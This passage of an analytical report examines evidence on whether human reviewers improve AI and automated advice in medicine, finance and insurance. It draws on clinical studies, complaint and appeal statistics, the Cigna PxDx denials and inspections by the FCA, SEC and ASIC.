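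Fluent writing may also make reviewers less careful. Sarah Preum, who worked on an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations at Dartmouth, told Patient Care Online (*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing*, 2026) that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one". The AI drafts in that analysis often missed the clinical context. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident prose increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. Reviewers can be misled without fluent prose, since the radiologists followed wrong suggestions that consisted only of a category on a scale. Explaining the AI's reasoning does not reliably prevent such errors. It can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

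Reviewers often depend on information that the software gathered. A physician who sees only the AI's summary may notice that a drug is wrong for the symptoms listed, but not that the patient left out a symptom. Talking to the patient would give the physician a chance to find it.

### What physicians caught at Cedars-Sinai

Physicians at the Cedars-Sinai clinic talked to each patient by video. Zeltzer and colleagues studied 111 visits where the AI and the physician differed and at least one of them did badly, to see why graders preferred one recommendation over the other. The graders preferred the physician's decision in 40 of these visits.

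In some of the 40 cases, patients had told the physician something they had not told the AI, such as a recent COVID-19 infection. In others, the physician could see on video that the AI's diagnosis was wrong. Physicians also avoided sending young, healthy people with COVID-19 to the emergency department. They sometimes picked up warning signs the AI had missed, as with a patient with a history of heart failure who was coughing at night.

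The physicians may have made these decisions without looking at the AI's advice, but the decisions are still good evidence that a person with independent access to the patient can supply what the software lacks.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, looked for signs that physicians were copying the output of a chatbot used before specialist consultations. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other physicians. The two groups also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. That seems right, but physicians who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result, so the comparison doesn't show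 how many of the chatbot's errors physicians caught.

Even Recchia's untrained participants moved towards the chatbot's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. Those who read arguments for both possible answers before questioning the chatbot did better than the others on the questions it had got wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

### Can a person and software beat either alone?

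Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, as Recchia and colleagues summarise. The combination tended to do worse than the better one alone at making decisions, but better at creating content. It beat both when the person was better than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. There was no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

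The arithmetic shows why the balance shifts as software improves. Using the symbols from the first section, review raises accuracy only if

***e* × *d* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f***

The left side is the share of all cases in which the reviewer fixes wrong advice, and the right side is the share in which they spoil right advice. If a reviewer fixes 40% of errors and 25% of the software's advice is wrong, they can spoil up to 13% of the right advice before doing more harm than good. That limit falls to about 2% if 5% of the advice is wrong, and to 0.4% if 1% is wrong. A reviewer who improved the advice from poor software could therefore make the advice from good software worse, even if they were just as careful.

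A person using software can do better than either alone if each can answer questions the other can't. In a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people using a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the chatbot had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. Some of the success could be explained by the simpler strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise trusting the chatbot. This works only as long as people can answer questions that the chatbot can't.

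In a trial published later in 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested 50 physicians on written cases. Those who could use an AI model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so the physicians who could use it apparently made little use of its better answers.

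Later results have been more mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and suggests that training may increase the benefit. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) describes a trial in which structured training in AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. But the trained physicians in Pakistan still followed some planted errors, so training may help people use good advice more than it helps them reject bad advice.

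A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors drew on this result and Vaccaro's in a *JAMA* essay, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having a human correct it is likely to make care worse. They say this is because people tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and because people lose skill when they rely on software.

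The same reviewer can show both automation bias and distrust of algorithms. Recchia's participants accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers and rejected some of its right ones. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of them have financial interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

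### When the software is the better judge

The Cedars-Sinai study allows a rough test of this argument in a real clinic. The graders rated each recommendation as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' decisions. Zeltzer and colleagues also report how often the two coincided, which gives these approximate numbers for the 461 visits:

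| | Physician's decision not harmful | Physician's decision potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's advice not harmful** | 435 visits | 13 visits |
| **AI's advice potentially harmful** | 4 or 5 visits | 8 visits |

In four or five visits, the physician avoided a potentially harmful recommendation from the AI. In about 13, the physician made a potentially harmful decision when the AI's advice was not harmful. If the physicians had always followed the AI, they would have made about 13 potentially harmful decisions instead of about 21, but the patients in those four or five visits would have been worse off.

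The pattern is similar if inadequate recommendations also count as failures. Only the AI failed in about 38 visits, and only the physician failed in about 70.

If the physician and the AI had caught each other's dangerous mistakes every time, only eight potentially harmful decisions would have remained, fewer than either made alone. The physicians could therefore have corrected some of the AI's mistakes, even though the AI was better on average. But it is hard to know which of the two to believe in a particular visit.

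These numbers are small, and the graders knew which recommendations came from the AI. When the AI and the physician differed, more than half of the visits needed a third person to grade them, which suggests that quality was often a matter of opinion. The study also left out 133 visits in which the AI withheld its recommendations because its confidence was low, and physicians may have been most useful in those visits.

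Since then, AI's lead over physicians on hard diagnoses has grown. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (May 2026) summarised a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on several kinds of task, including real emergency cases. In October, Microsoft published another comparison in *Science*, testing its system MAI-DxO, in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

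According to Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24, TechCrunch objected that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, not to generalists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was a simulation and did not establish whether patients would fare better. The study also compared physicians with the AI, so it did not measure what happens when physicians review the AI's work.

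A hypothetical calculation suggests how hard that review would be. In 100 of the very hard cases, MAI-DxO would misdiagnose 17. A generalist who noticed 40% of these errors would spot about seven. Finding the right diagnosis is harder than noticing an error, and if the generalist found it in 36% of those seven cases, review would add two or three correct diagnoses. Wrongly changing three of the AI's 83 correct diagnoses would cancel the gain. The generalist might do better by calling in a specialist whenever something looked wrong, since this requires only a well-founded suspicion.

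### What a service would have to measure

A reviewer can lower the average quality of advice and still make clients safer. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a physician turns two potentially harmful recommendations into optimal ones and 30 optimal ones into merely reasonable ones. On the four-point scale from the Cedars-Sinai study, the first change adds six points and the second subtracts 30, so the average score falls. But if each harmful recommendation would have done more than 15 times as much harm as a slightly worse treatment, patients are better off overall.

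To find out whether its reviewers help, a service would have to keep both the software's original advice and the version the client received, and record whether the reviewer opened the advice. Independent experts could then grade both versions without knowing which was which, using the full facts of the case and recording how serious each error was. They would also have to grade cases in which the reviewer changed nothing.

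Expert grades still don't show what happened to the client. A service could follow clients over time to see whether the treatment worked or the tax return was accepted. To measure the effect of review, it could randomly assign low-risk cases to receive advice with or without review and compare the results. Serious errors may be so rare that such a trial would need many thousands of cases to detect a difference. Planting known errors would then be a quicker way to measure how often reviewers catch them, but it would not show how often reviewers make good advice worse.

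## What do complaints and appeals show?

Planting errors and regrading old cases takes money and effort, but complaints arrive without anyone organising a study. A justified complaint about wrong advice reveals an error that got past everyone in the human layer and that the client then noticed. It shows that the service failed in one case, but it is a poor guide to how often the service fails:

**complaints about wrong advice = wrong advice reaching clients × share that clients notice × share of those clients who complain**

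In the first section's hypothetical service, the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the reviewer stops 20. Suppose clients notice a fifth of the errors that reach them, and half of those who notice complain. The table compares this service with two that have no reviewer. In one of these, a friendly adviser makes clients half as likely to notice an error.

| Service | Errors reaching clients | Share noticed | Expected complaints |
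|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 30 | 20% | 3 |
| No reviewer | 50 | 20% | 5 |
| No reviewer, friendly adviser | 50 | 10% | 2.5 |

The service with the friendly adviser gives wrong advice to 20 more clients than the one with the reviewer, yet it will probably receive slightly fewer complaints. A low complaint rate may mean that the advice is good or that clients can't tell when it is bad, and reassurance can make bad advice harder for them to recognize.

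Investors also notice losses more easily than errors. They may be delighted with a fund that is far too risky for them while markets rise, and may complain about a suitable one after a crash.

### What the ombudsmen count

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Its response to the Mills Review (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026) reports "very few complaints" about firms' use of AI, without giving a number, although about three-quarters of UK financial firms now use it.

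Clients may have little to complain about, but they may also not know that AI was involved. Someone whose pension ends up in an unsuitable fund can complain about the fund without knowing that software chose it. The ombudsman wants the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to expect firms to explain how AI contributed to an outcome. It also wants clearer rules on record keeping and on how customers reach a human. These requests suggest that it doesn't routinely receive this information. To judge human oversight, it would also need to know whether a person reviewed the advice and what they changed.

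The ombudsman's figures leave out some bad advice, because complaints about financial "advice" from an unregulated firm or AI platform fall outside the ombudsman's remit. That remit may change, since the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists securing and adapting the "regulatory perimeter" first among its seven priority recommendations.

Complaint trends are also becoming harder to interpret because consumers use AI to write their complaints. From a small early sample, the ombudsman estimates that AI contributed to up to 35% of people's responses to its initial assessments. It finds that heavy AI use can make people more entrenched and affects how many cases go to an ombudsman for a final decision. Complaints could therefore rise because complaining has become easier, even if advice has not got worse.

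Australia publishes more detailed figures. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) received 100,745 complaints in the year to June 2025, 4% fewer than the year before, according to The Adviser. But complaints about investments and advice rose by 18%, according to Money Management. Broker News' *AFCA complaints top 100,000 as advice and insurance issues grow* attributes the rise to the collapse of several investment providers and quotes AFCA's criticism of conflicted advice.

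AFCA sorts these complaints by product and by issue. Complaints about "inappropriate advice" fell from 706 to 393, while complaints that advisers had failed to act in the client's best interests rose by 124%. AFCA explained that it was considering more cases of the second kind, so the fall may not mean that advice improved. Neither category shows whether software produced the advice or whether a person reviewed it.

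### Five complaints about Nutmeg

Individual decisions contain more detail than statistics. Five of the ombudsman's published decisions about Nutmeg, a British automated investment service that also employs human advisers, illustrate what clients complain about.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4607377* is the closest to a ruling on the human part of the service. Nutmeg required a client to speak to an adviser before he could move his pension into drawdown, which means taking money from the pension while the rest stays invested. The ombudsman found that Nutmeg had explained this requirement clearly enough. Nutmeg had given an opinion on whether drawdown was right for him, but he could have gone ahead regardless. He instead moved his pension elsewhere and paid extra fees, for which the ombudsman did not hold Nutmeg responsible.

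This client objected to a human step that hindered him. If Nutmeg's opinion was sound, that step worked as intended and still led to a complaint. An adviser who let him proceed might have avoided a complaint, at least until his money ran short.

The other four decisions concern administration. In *DRN-4307442*, Nutmeg had to pay a client £100 for the distress a transfer error caused her. In *DRN-4900255*, a client could not see a record of his withdrawal and found two online chats with staff unhelpful. *DRN-4150289* concerned a client's annual allowance for a tax-free savings account, and *DRN-4889565* concerned Nutmeg's practice of trading only on Mondays and Thursdays. None of the five decisions is about an adviser who let a wrong recommendation through.

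That may be because clients notice a missing withdrawal much more easily than an unsuitable portfolio. Early settlement also keeps cases out of the public record. AFCA, the Australian authority, explains that a complaint first goes back to the firm, then to negotiation and then to a preliminary assessment. A dispute reaches a binding decision only if all three fail to resolve it. A firm that knows its adviser made an obvious mistake has good reason to settle early.

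### Appeals against American health insurers

American health insurance has much better figures on contested decisions, although these decisions are about coverage rather than advice. The insurer decides whether to pay for care that a doctor has usually recommended. Patients know when they have been refused coverage, and often have a doctor who disagrees with the refusal, so appeals should expose a larger share of mistakes than complaints about advice do.

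The most complete figures are for Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, and often require prior authorisation, meaning that the insurer must approve treatment before the patient receives it. The American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* summarises an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded.

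KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests in 2025, and that 67% of appeals against these denials succeeded. The success rate ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene. These newer figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% doesn't prove that first decisions improved.

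KFF thinks AI and other technology partly explain why insurers now typically answer within about a day. But these overturn rates combine initial denials by software and by people, so they can't show which makes more mistakes.

### The 900 denials that nobody appealed

Suppose that an insurer issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal 100 and win 80. The overturn rate is 80%, but that is a share of appeals. Measured against all denials, at least 8% did not survive review. The other 900 could contain no bad denials or hundreds. If *u* is the share of unappealed denials that would also have failed on review, then

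**share of all denials that would fail = 8% + (90% × *u*)**

| Unappealed denials that would fail | Number among the 900 | Total among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 80 (8%) |
| 10% | 90 | 170 (17%) |
| 40% | 360 | 440 (44%) |
| 80% | 720 | 800 (80%) |

The same appeals are consistent with every row. For 2024, the calculation gives about 380,000 successful appeals, or 9.3% of denials, and about 3.6 million denials that nobody contested.

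People who quote overturn rates often ignore how appealed decisions differ from the rest. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes social media posts about the insurer UnitedHealth using an AI with a "90% error rate" to deny care. Even if patients won 90% of their appeals against a system's denials, its error rate could be far lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

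For the same reason, *u* is probably below the overturn rate, but it is unlikely to be zero, because patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal or may not know how. Two federal reports from 2026 on care after a hospital stay suggest how much the willingness to appeal varies. The first two columns below come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the third is their product.

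| Requested care | Denials that patients appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Minimum share of denials that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | about 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | about 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | about 13% |

The success rates differ greatly, but the minimum shares are close together. Patients contested 18% of skilled nursing denials, and nearly all of those appeals succeeded. It is hard to believe that appeals of the remaining denials would all have failed.

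A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless. The original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. KFF also points out that if a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating, so the insurer may prefer to reverse the denial itself. But the health department's inspector general, whose office wrote the two reports, concluded that the 95% rate for skilled nursing indicates that some patients were "initially denied medically necessary care", according to the AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*.

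Winning an appeal does not undo all the harm of an initial denial, which delayed this care by five to six days on average. Many patients pay part of the cost of each extra day in hospital.

### Signing denials in bulk at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") used by the insurer Cigna. The software compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a physician employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

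Former employees said the physicians signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal documents, the physicians denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Alan Muney, the physician who led the system's development, said that Cigna had previously paid many cheap claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Former executives said that processing a denial could cost up to a few hundred dollars. PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A full review of each claim could easily have cost more than it saved.

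Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would contest the other 285,000.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the few who persisted. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary. If he had stopped after the first appeal, his case would have appeared in the statistics as a correct denial.

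### Cigna's defence

Cigna replied that the reports grossly mischaracterised a simple process for paying doctors faster. It says it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost procedures, and only after treatment, so no patient goes without care. The software pays 94% of the claims automatically. A doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a corrected diagnosis code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied claim. Cigna also says its medical directors review claims whose codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them.

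This answer is partly sound. A wrong code is a clerical problem, and resubmitting the claim may be quicker than appealing, so the appeal rate may understate how many denials doctors get corrected. But the 94% consists of claims the software paid without sending them to a physician, so it doesn't show how carefully physicians examined the rest, and 1.2 seconds seems too short for a physician to review anything meaningful.

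Cigna says that PxDx does not involve algorithms or AI, and it repeated in court that PxDx is not an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). Software that matches codes is much simpler than a language model. But for judging human oversight, the technology matters less than whether the physician considered the case.

A federal judge has taken a similar view. Patients sued Cigna in 2023, arguing that their insurance plans promised decisions by a medical director. Cigna answered that medical directors did make the decisions, using PxDx. The judge's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that, on the patients' account, physicians who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.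 At this stage the court had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so it has not decided whether Cigna's physicians behaved as alleged.

Cigna won other parts of the ruling. The court accepted evidence from one of Cigna's medical officers that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, also reports Cigna's argument that the lawsuits rest on a basic misunderstanding of PxDx. Another plaintiff had a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claim, but said he learned of the practice only years later, from ProPublica's article. Even patients who sue evidently find it hard to tell whether software or a physician denied their claims.

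In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 24 August, the two sides in the case reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the remaining plaintiffs ask in October to represent a wider class of patients. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut.

Appeals also leave out the errors that a careful reviewer catches in time. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who checked files that the company's nurses had prepared. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file and prevented an almost certain denial, so the family had nothing to appeal. She said that her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing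 her job. Cigna tracked the time her corrections took, but an appeals record would not include the corrections themselves.

### Auditing the cases that nobody contests

A random audit would estimate *u* directly. The insurer in the example could draw 100 of its 900 unappealed denials at random and give the complete files to independent physicians. If they found that 10 should have been approved, the best estimate would be 90 bad denials among the 900, and 170 among all 1,000. With a sample this small, the true number among the 900 could plausibly be between about 45 and 160. If the physicians found none, the plausible upper limit would be 3%, or 27 denials, by the rule of thumb from the Utah pilots.

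Even a rough estimate like this would rule out most of the possibilities that appeals leave open. One physician could examine 100 files in about 33 hours, at the 20 minutes per case that graders needed in the Cedars-Sinai study.

The same method could distinguish a service that gives good advice from one whose clients can't tell that its advice is bad. Auditors would need to judge each recommendation on what the service knew or should have asked at the time, because an unsuitable fund may still have made money. They would also need to contact some clients, since the file may leave out a debt or an illness.

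An ombudsman is badly placed to do this because it works from the disputes that clients bring. In its decision about Nutmeg's trading days, the UK ombudsman said it is the FCA's job to look at wider issues in how businesses operate.

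## What have regulators found when they looked inside firms?

Unlike an ombudsman, a regulator can demand a firm's records of cases that nobody has complained about. It could use them to check whether the firm has a policy of human review, whether staff follow it, and whether reviewers recognise wrong advice. Financial regulators in Britain (2018), the United States (2021) and Australia (2024) have reported on such inspections. They found many weaknesses in firms' policies and records, but none published figures on how often reviewers caught wrong advice.

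Regulators also publish guidance, speeches and reviews of where the industry is heading. These are good evidence of what regulators think about human oversight, but weaker evidence of what firms do.

### Britain, 2018: advisers who left no record

The FCA inspected ten British firms. Seven managed clients' investments online at their own discretion, and these were more than half of the firms in that market. The other three gave one-off investment advice entirely through software, so their clients were not supposed to deal with a human adviser.

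The FCA's *Automated investment services* mostly describes missing information about clients. Many of the seven online managers did not properly assess clients' knowledge, objectives or capacity to bear losses. Some never asked about knowledge and experience because they thought their service suited everyone. Most could not show that their information about existing clients was adequate and up to date. Some of the automated advice services asked too little about debts and other outgoings, and relied on assumptions instead.

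A reviewer working only from these clients' files would have had the same gaps as the software.

The FCA found that advisers had occasionally intervened in automated advice without recording what they did. Without a record, nobody could tell whether they had corrected mistakes or made new ones, and the firm would struggle to show that the final advice was suitable. Some services also let clients disregard the advice without warning them, which made it unclear whether a client had bought an investment because of the advice or in spite of it.

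Some advisers belonged to networks, groups that oversee their member firms. Some of these advisers and their networks were unclear about how they shared responsibility for the automated advice, so each could easily have assumed that the other was checking it.

The FCA went further than reading policies and assessed how well firms judged what was suitable for their clients. But it examined the advice, not the people who might have corrected it, so the results don't show whether human checks worked. The FCA sent each firm a feedback letter, and many made significant changes to their disclosures and suitability processes in response.

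### The United States, 2021: nobody assigned to check

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers, published its examiners' findings on robo-advisers in *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* on 9 November 2021. The document reports that many more advisers had begun offering automated services. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2021), whose summary does not give the number of firms, nearly all the advisers examined received a deficiency letter.

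A deficiency letter lists what a firm should correct. It is not a penalty, and a firm can receive one for a fault that harmed nobody. "Nearly all" therefore doesn't mean that nearly all robo-advisers gave bad advice.

Some of the faults were serious, though. BCLP's *The SEC Declares "You All Fail"* (2021) lists inadequate policies, procedures and testing, and advice that was not in each client's best interest. CSS's *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert on Robo-Advisers* adds that many firms had no policy for assessing whether their algorithms performed as intended, or for ensuring that clients' portfolios were rebalanced as promised.

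These firms often had no human check even in their written procedures. An adviser could have told a worried client in good faith that the software was rebalancing the portfolio when the firm had no procedure for checking whether it was. The examiners tested whether firms met their duties to clients, which the National Law Review's *SEC Observes Compliance Deficiencies in Digital Investment Advisory Services* (2021) summarises as giving clear disclosures and acting in clients' best interests. The published findings do not measure how well staff spotted bad recommendations.

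### Australia, 2024: four meanings of "human in the loop"

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses financial firms, asked 23 of them about human oversight for its report *Beware the gap* (2024). The firms work in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice. In December 2023, they were using or developing AI in 624 ways that affected consumers.

Most of the firms told ASIC that most of their models had a "human in the loop", but they used the phrase for at least four arrangements. The table compares these using the earlier numbers: 1,000 cases, 50 errors, and a reviewer who catches and corrects 40% of the errors they see. In this hypothetical example, the software refers 100 cases as exceptions, and these contain half the errors.

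| What the firm means by a human in the loop | Cases a person sees in time | Errors that person stops |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides, using the model's output | 1,000 | 20 |
| A person reviews exceptions | 100 | 10 |
| People were involved in training the model | 0 | 0 |
| A person periodically tests the model | 0 | 0 |

Training and testing can still prevent errors by improving the model, even though they stop none of these wrong decisions. But only the first arrangement requires a person to act on every output before it takes effect. A firm could give the regulator the same answer whether it stopped 20 wrong decisions or none.

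ASIC judged that some firms' arrangements did not provide enough oversight, particularly where the firm did not fully understand its models. Its evidence came from firms' answers and documents, and from meetings with 12 of the firms in June 2024. From these it learned a good deal about what firms intended their reviewers to do. But it did not test the outcomes of individual uses, so it learned very little about how many errors those reviewers caught.

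Some firms cited human oversight in response to concerns about their software. Australian law requires firms to aim financial products at the customers they suit, and using an AI model to select people for marketing could break this rule. Firms had generally not identified this risk, and when ASIC raised it, they pointed to their existing controls or to a human in the loop. Others recognised that a model might produce a wrong output, but noted that staff could override it or the customer could contest it. They had not considered that a customer might give up on the transaction, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved, and that a staff override would then come too late.

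Green criticised this habit in governments, and ASIC showed some of it too. ASIC reasoned that many uses of AI carried less risk to consumers because the AI only improved efficiency or passed its output to an accountable human decision-maker. That is plausible, but it depends on the decision-maker noticing when the output is wrong, which ASIC had not tested.

### The score that nobody could explain

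One firm in the Australian review used an AI model to predict which borrowers would default. The model's score was only one input into the lending decision, but it could lead to a refusal or a smaller loan. About ten months after the model went live, an internal report to a senior committee stated that the firm had built it with "limited understanding" of an outside company's platform. The report described the model as a "black box" because nobody could explain which variables affected an applicant's score.

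A lending officer at this firm could still have checked an applicant's payslips. But if the score was surprisingly low, the officer could not tell whether the model had detected a real risk or made a mistake. Even with full authority to override the score, the officer might have had no good grounds for doing so.

The firm's own staff found the problem, so oversight eventually worked, but it was slow. The firm kept using the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one. Meanwhile, it planned to expand its use of AI because it feared falling behind competitors.

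ASIC also compared how two other firms handled problems with their credit models. At the first, an outside supplier recalibrated the scores. The firm noted that it had no time for thorough testing, and it kept no record of the effect. At the second, staff noticed unexpected scores during routine weekly monitoring, traced the cause, and looked for customers who had been harmed but found none. This is the clearest example in the three inspections of a human check that worked, and staff were checking the model as a whole rather than individual customers' cases.

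Such checks are harder when someone else has built the model. Outside companies had developed the models in 30% of the uses, and four of the 23 firms got all their models this way. One firm could not say what kind of AI some of its models used because suppliers were reluctant to reveal their intellectual property, so its reviewers could hardly have known where those models were likely to fail.

Firms were also using software to check their staff's work. Some analysed transcripts of customers' calls to see whether staff had met the firm's standards, and ASIC saw early examples of tools that look for signs of financial hardship that staff have missed.

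The Australian evidence is now old. Generative AI made up only 5% of the AI uses in operation at the end of 2023. ASIC expected rapid growth, and 14 of the 23 firms planned to use more AI within a year. Thirteen of those 14 were improving their governance at the same time or planning to, and only one appeared to have improved it beforehand.

### Britain looks again, 2026

The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision of firms, its discussions with the industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI with the regulator's help. Examples from such different settings can show what a fault looks like, but not how common it is. Firms that test their AI with the regulator are also presumably more careful than average.

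LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas that the findings cover: the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, meaning the ability to keep services running when something fails. The lawyers expect the FCA to scrutinise firms' use of AI more closely, and they advise firms to prepare evidence that they meet its expectations. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) highlights a risk that ASIC had also seen.

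In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle says the publication does little to clarify what the FCA expects. That matters because the FCA has long refused to write AI-specific rules, and firms have struggled to work out how the existing ones apply. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator is ready to act against AI failings across the industry. Firms would probably learn more from enforcement cases than from general examples, because the FCA would have to explain what a particular firm should have done.

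### Did clients get the reviews they paid for?

The FCA has better figures on whether human advisers deliver the reviews they charge for. Many British clients pay their adviser a yearly fee for ongoing advice, which includes a regular review of whether their investments still suit them. In February 2024 the FCA asked more than 20 of the largest advice firms how many of these reviews they had delivered, and it published the results a year later.

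Firms had delivered about 83% of the reviews that were due. In about 15% of cases, the client had declined the review or had not responded to the offer. In fewer than 2%, the firm had made no attempt to deliver the review.

These were mostly conventional advisers, not hybrid services, but the result counts against the suspicion that firms routinely charge for human reviews that never happen. It doesn't show what the reviews achieved, because a review counts as delivered whether the adviser spends an hour reassuring the client or discovers that the client's pension is in the wrong fund.

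A firm can also offer human attention that the client does not receive, as happened with the 15%. Clients who are too busy or anxious to reply may be the ones whose circumstances have changed most. The French savers similarly ignored their software's alerts when markets fell.

### The robot lawyer

Regulators can use enforcement cases to directly test a firm's claims about professional quality. DoNotPay, an American subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and offered to produce legal documents and help people pursue claims. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused it of making promises it could not support.

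The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to assess the quality and accuracy of its legal features. The company settled without admitting the allegations. It agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order, which became final in early 2025, bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

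DoNotPay lacked someone to test its product before the company advertised it. Just paying a lawyer to sign each document would not have fixed this, because the signature would not have shown that the documents were as good as a lawyer's own.

The same reasoning could apply to a hybrid service that advertises expert review. If the advertisement leads clients to believe that the expert will catch serious errors, a regulator could ask for proof. But such a case would be harder to win than the one against DoNotPay, which had no evidence for its claim. A firm with real professionals on staff can at least show that clients got the review it described. To prove that the review was worthless, the regulator would need the kind of test that inspectors have not yet published.

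### What the Mills Review adds

Sheldon Mills's review for the FCA, published in July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions, along with meetings, roundtables and consumer research, rather than an inspection. The FCA's board will decide what to do with the review's recommendations.

Mills finds that financial firms have mostly used AI for specific tasks and kept humans in the loop, but are already testing and introducing more autonomous systems. By 2030, many employees could be approving the software's actions or only watching the results. Mills says this will require "a clearer account of what human oversight actually involves". The four meanings that ASIC encountered suggest that such an account was already needed in 2023.

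Responsibility also becomes harder to trace when models keep changing and firms depend on outside suppliers. Even so, no firm asked Mills to change Britain's Senior Managers Regime, under which named executives answer for particular parts of a business. Firms wanted to know how to comply with it as they automate more. Mills agrees that the regime should stay but concedes that regulators and firms still have to work out how it will operate.

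### Approving each case or answering for all of them

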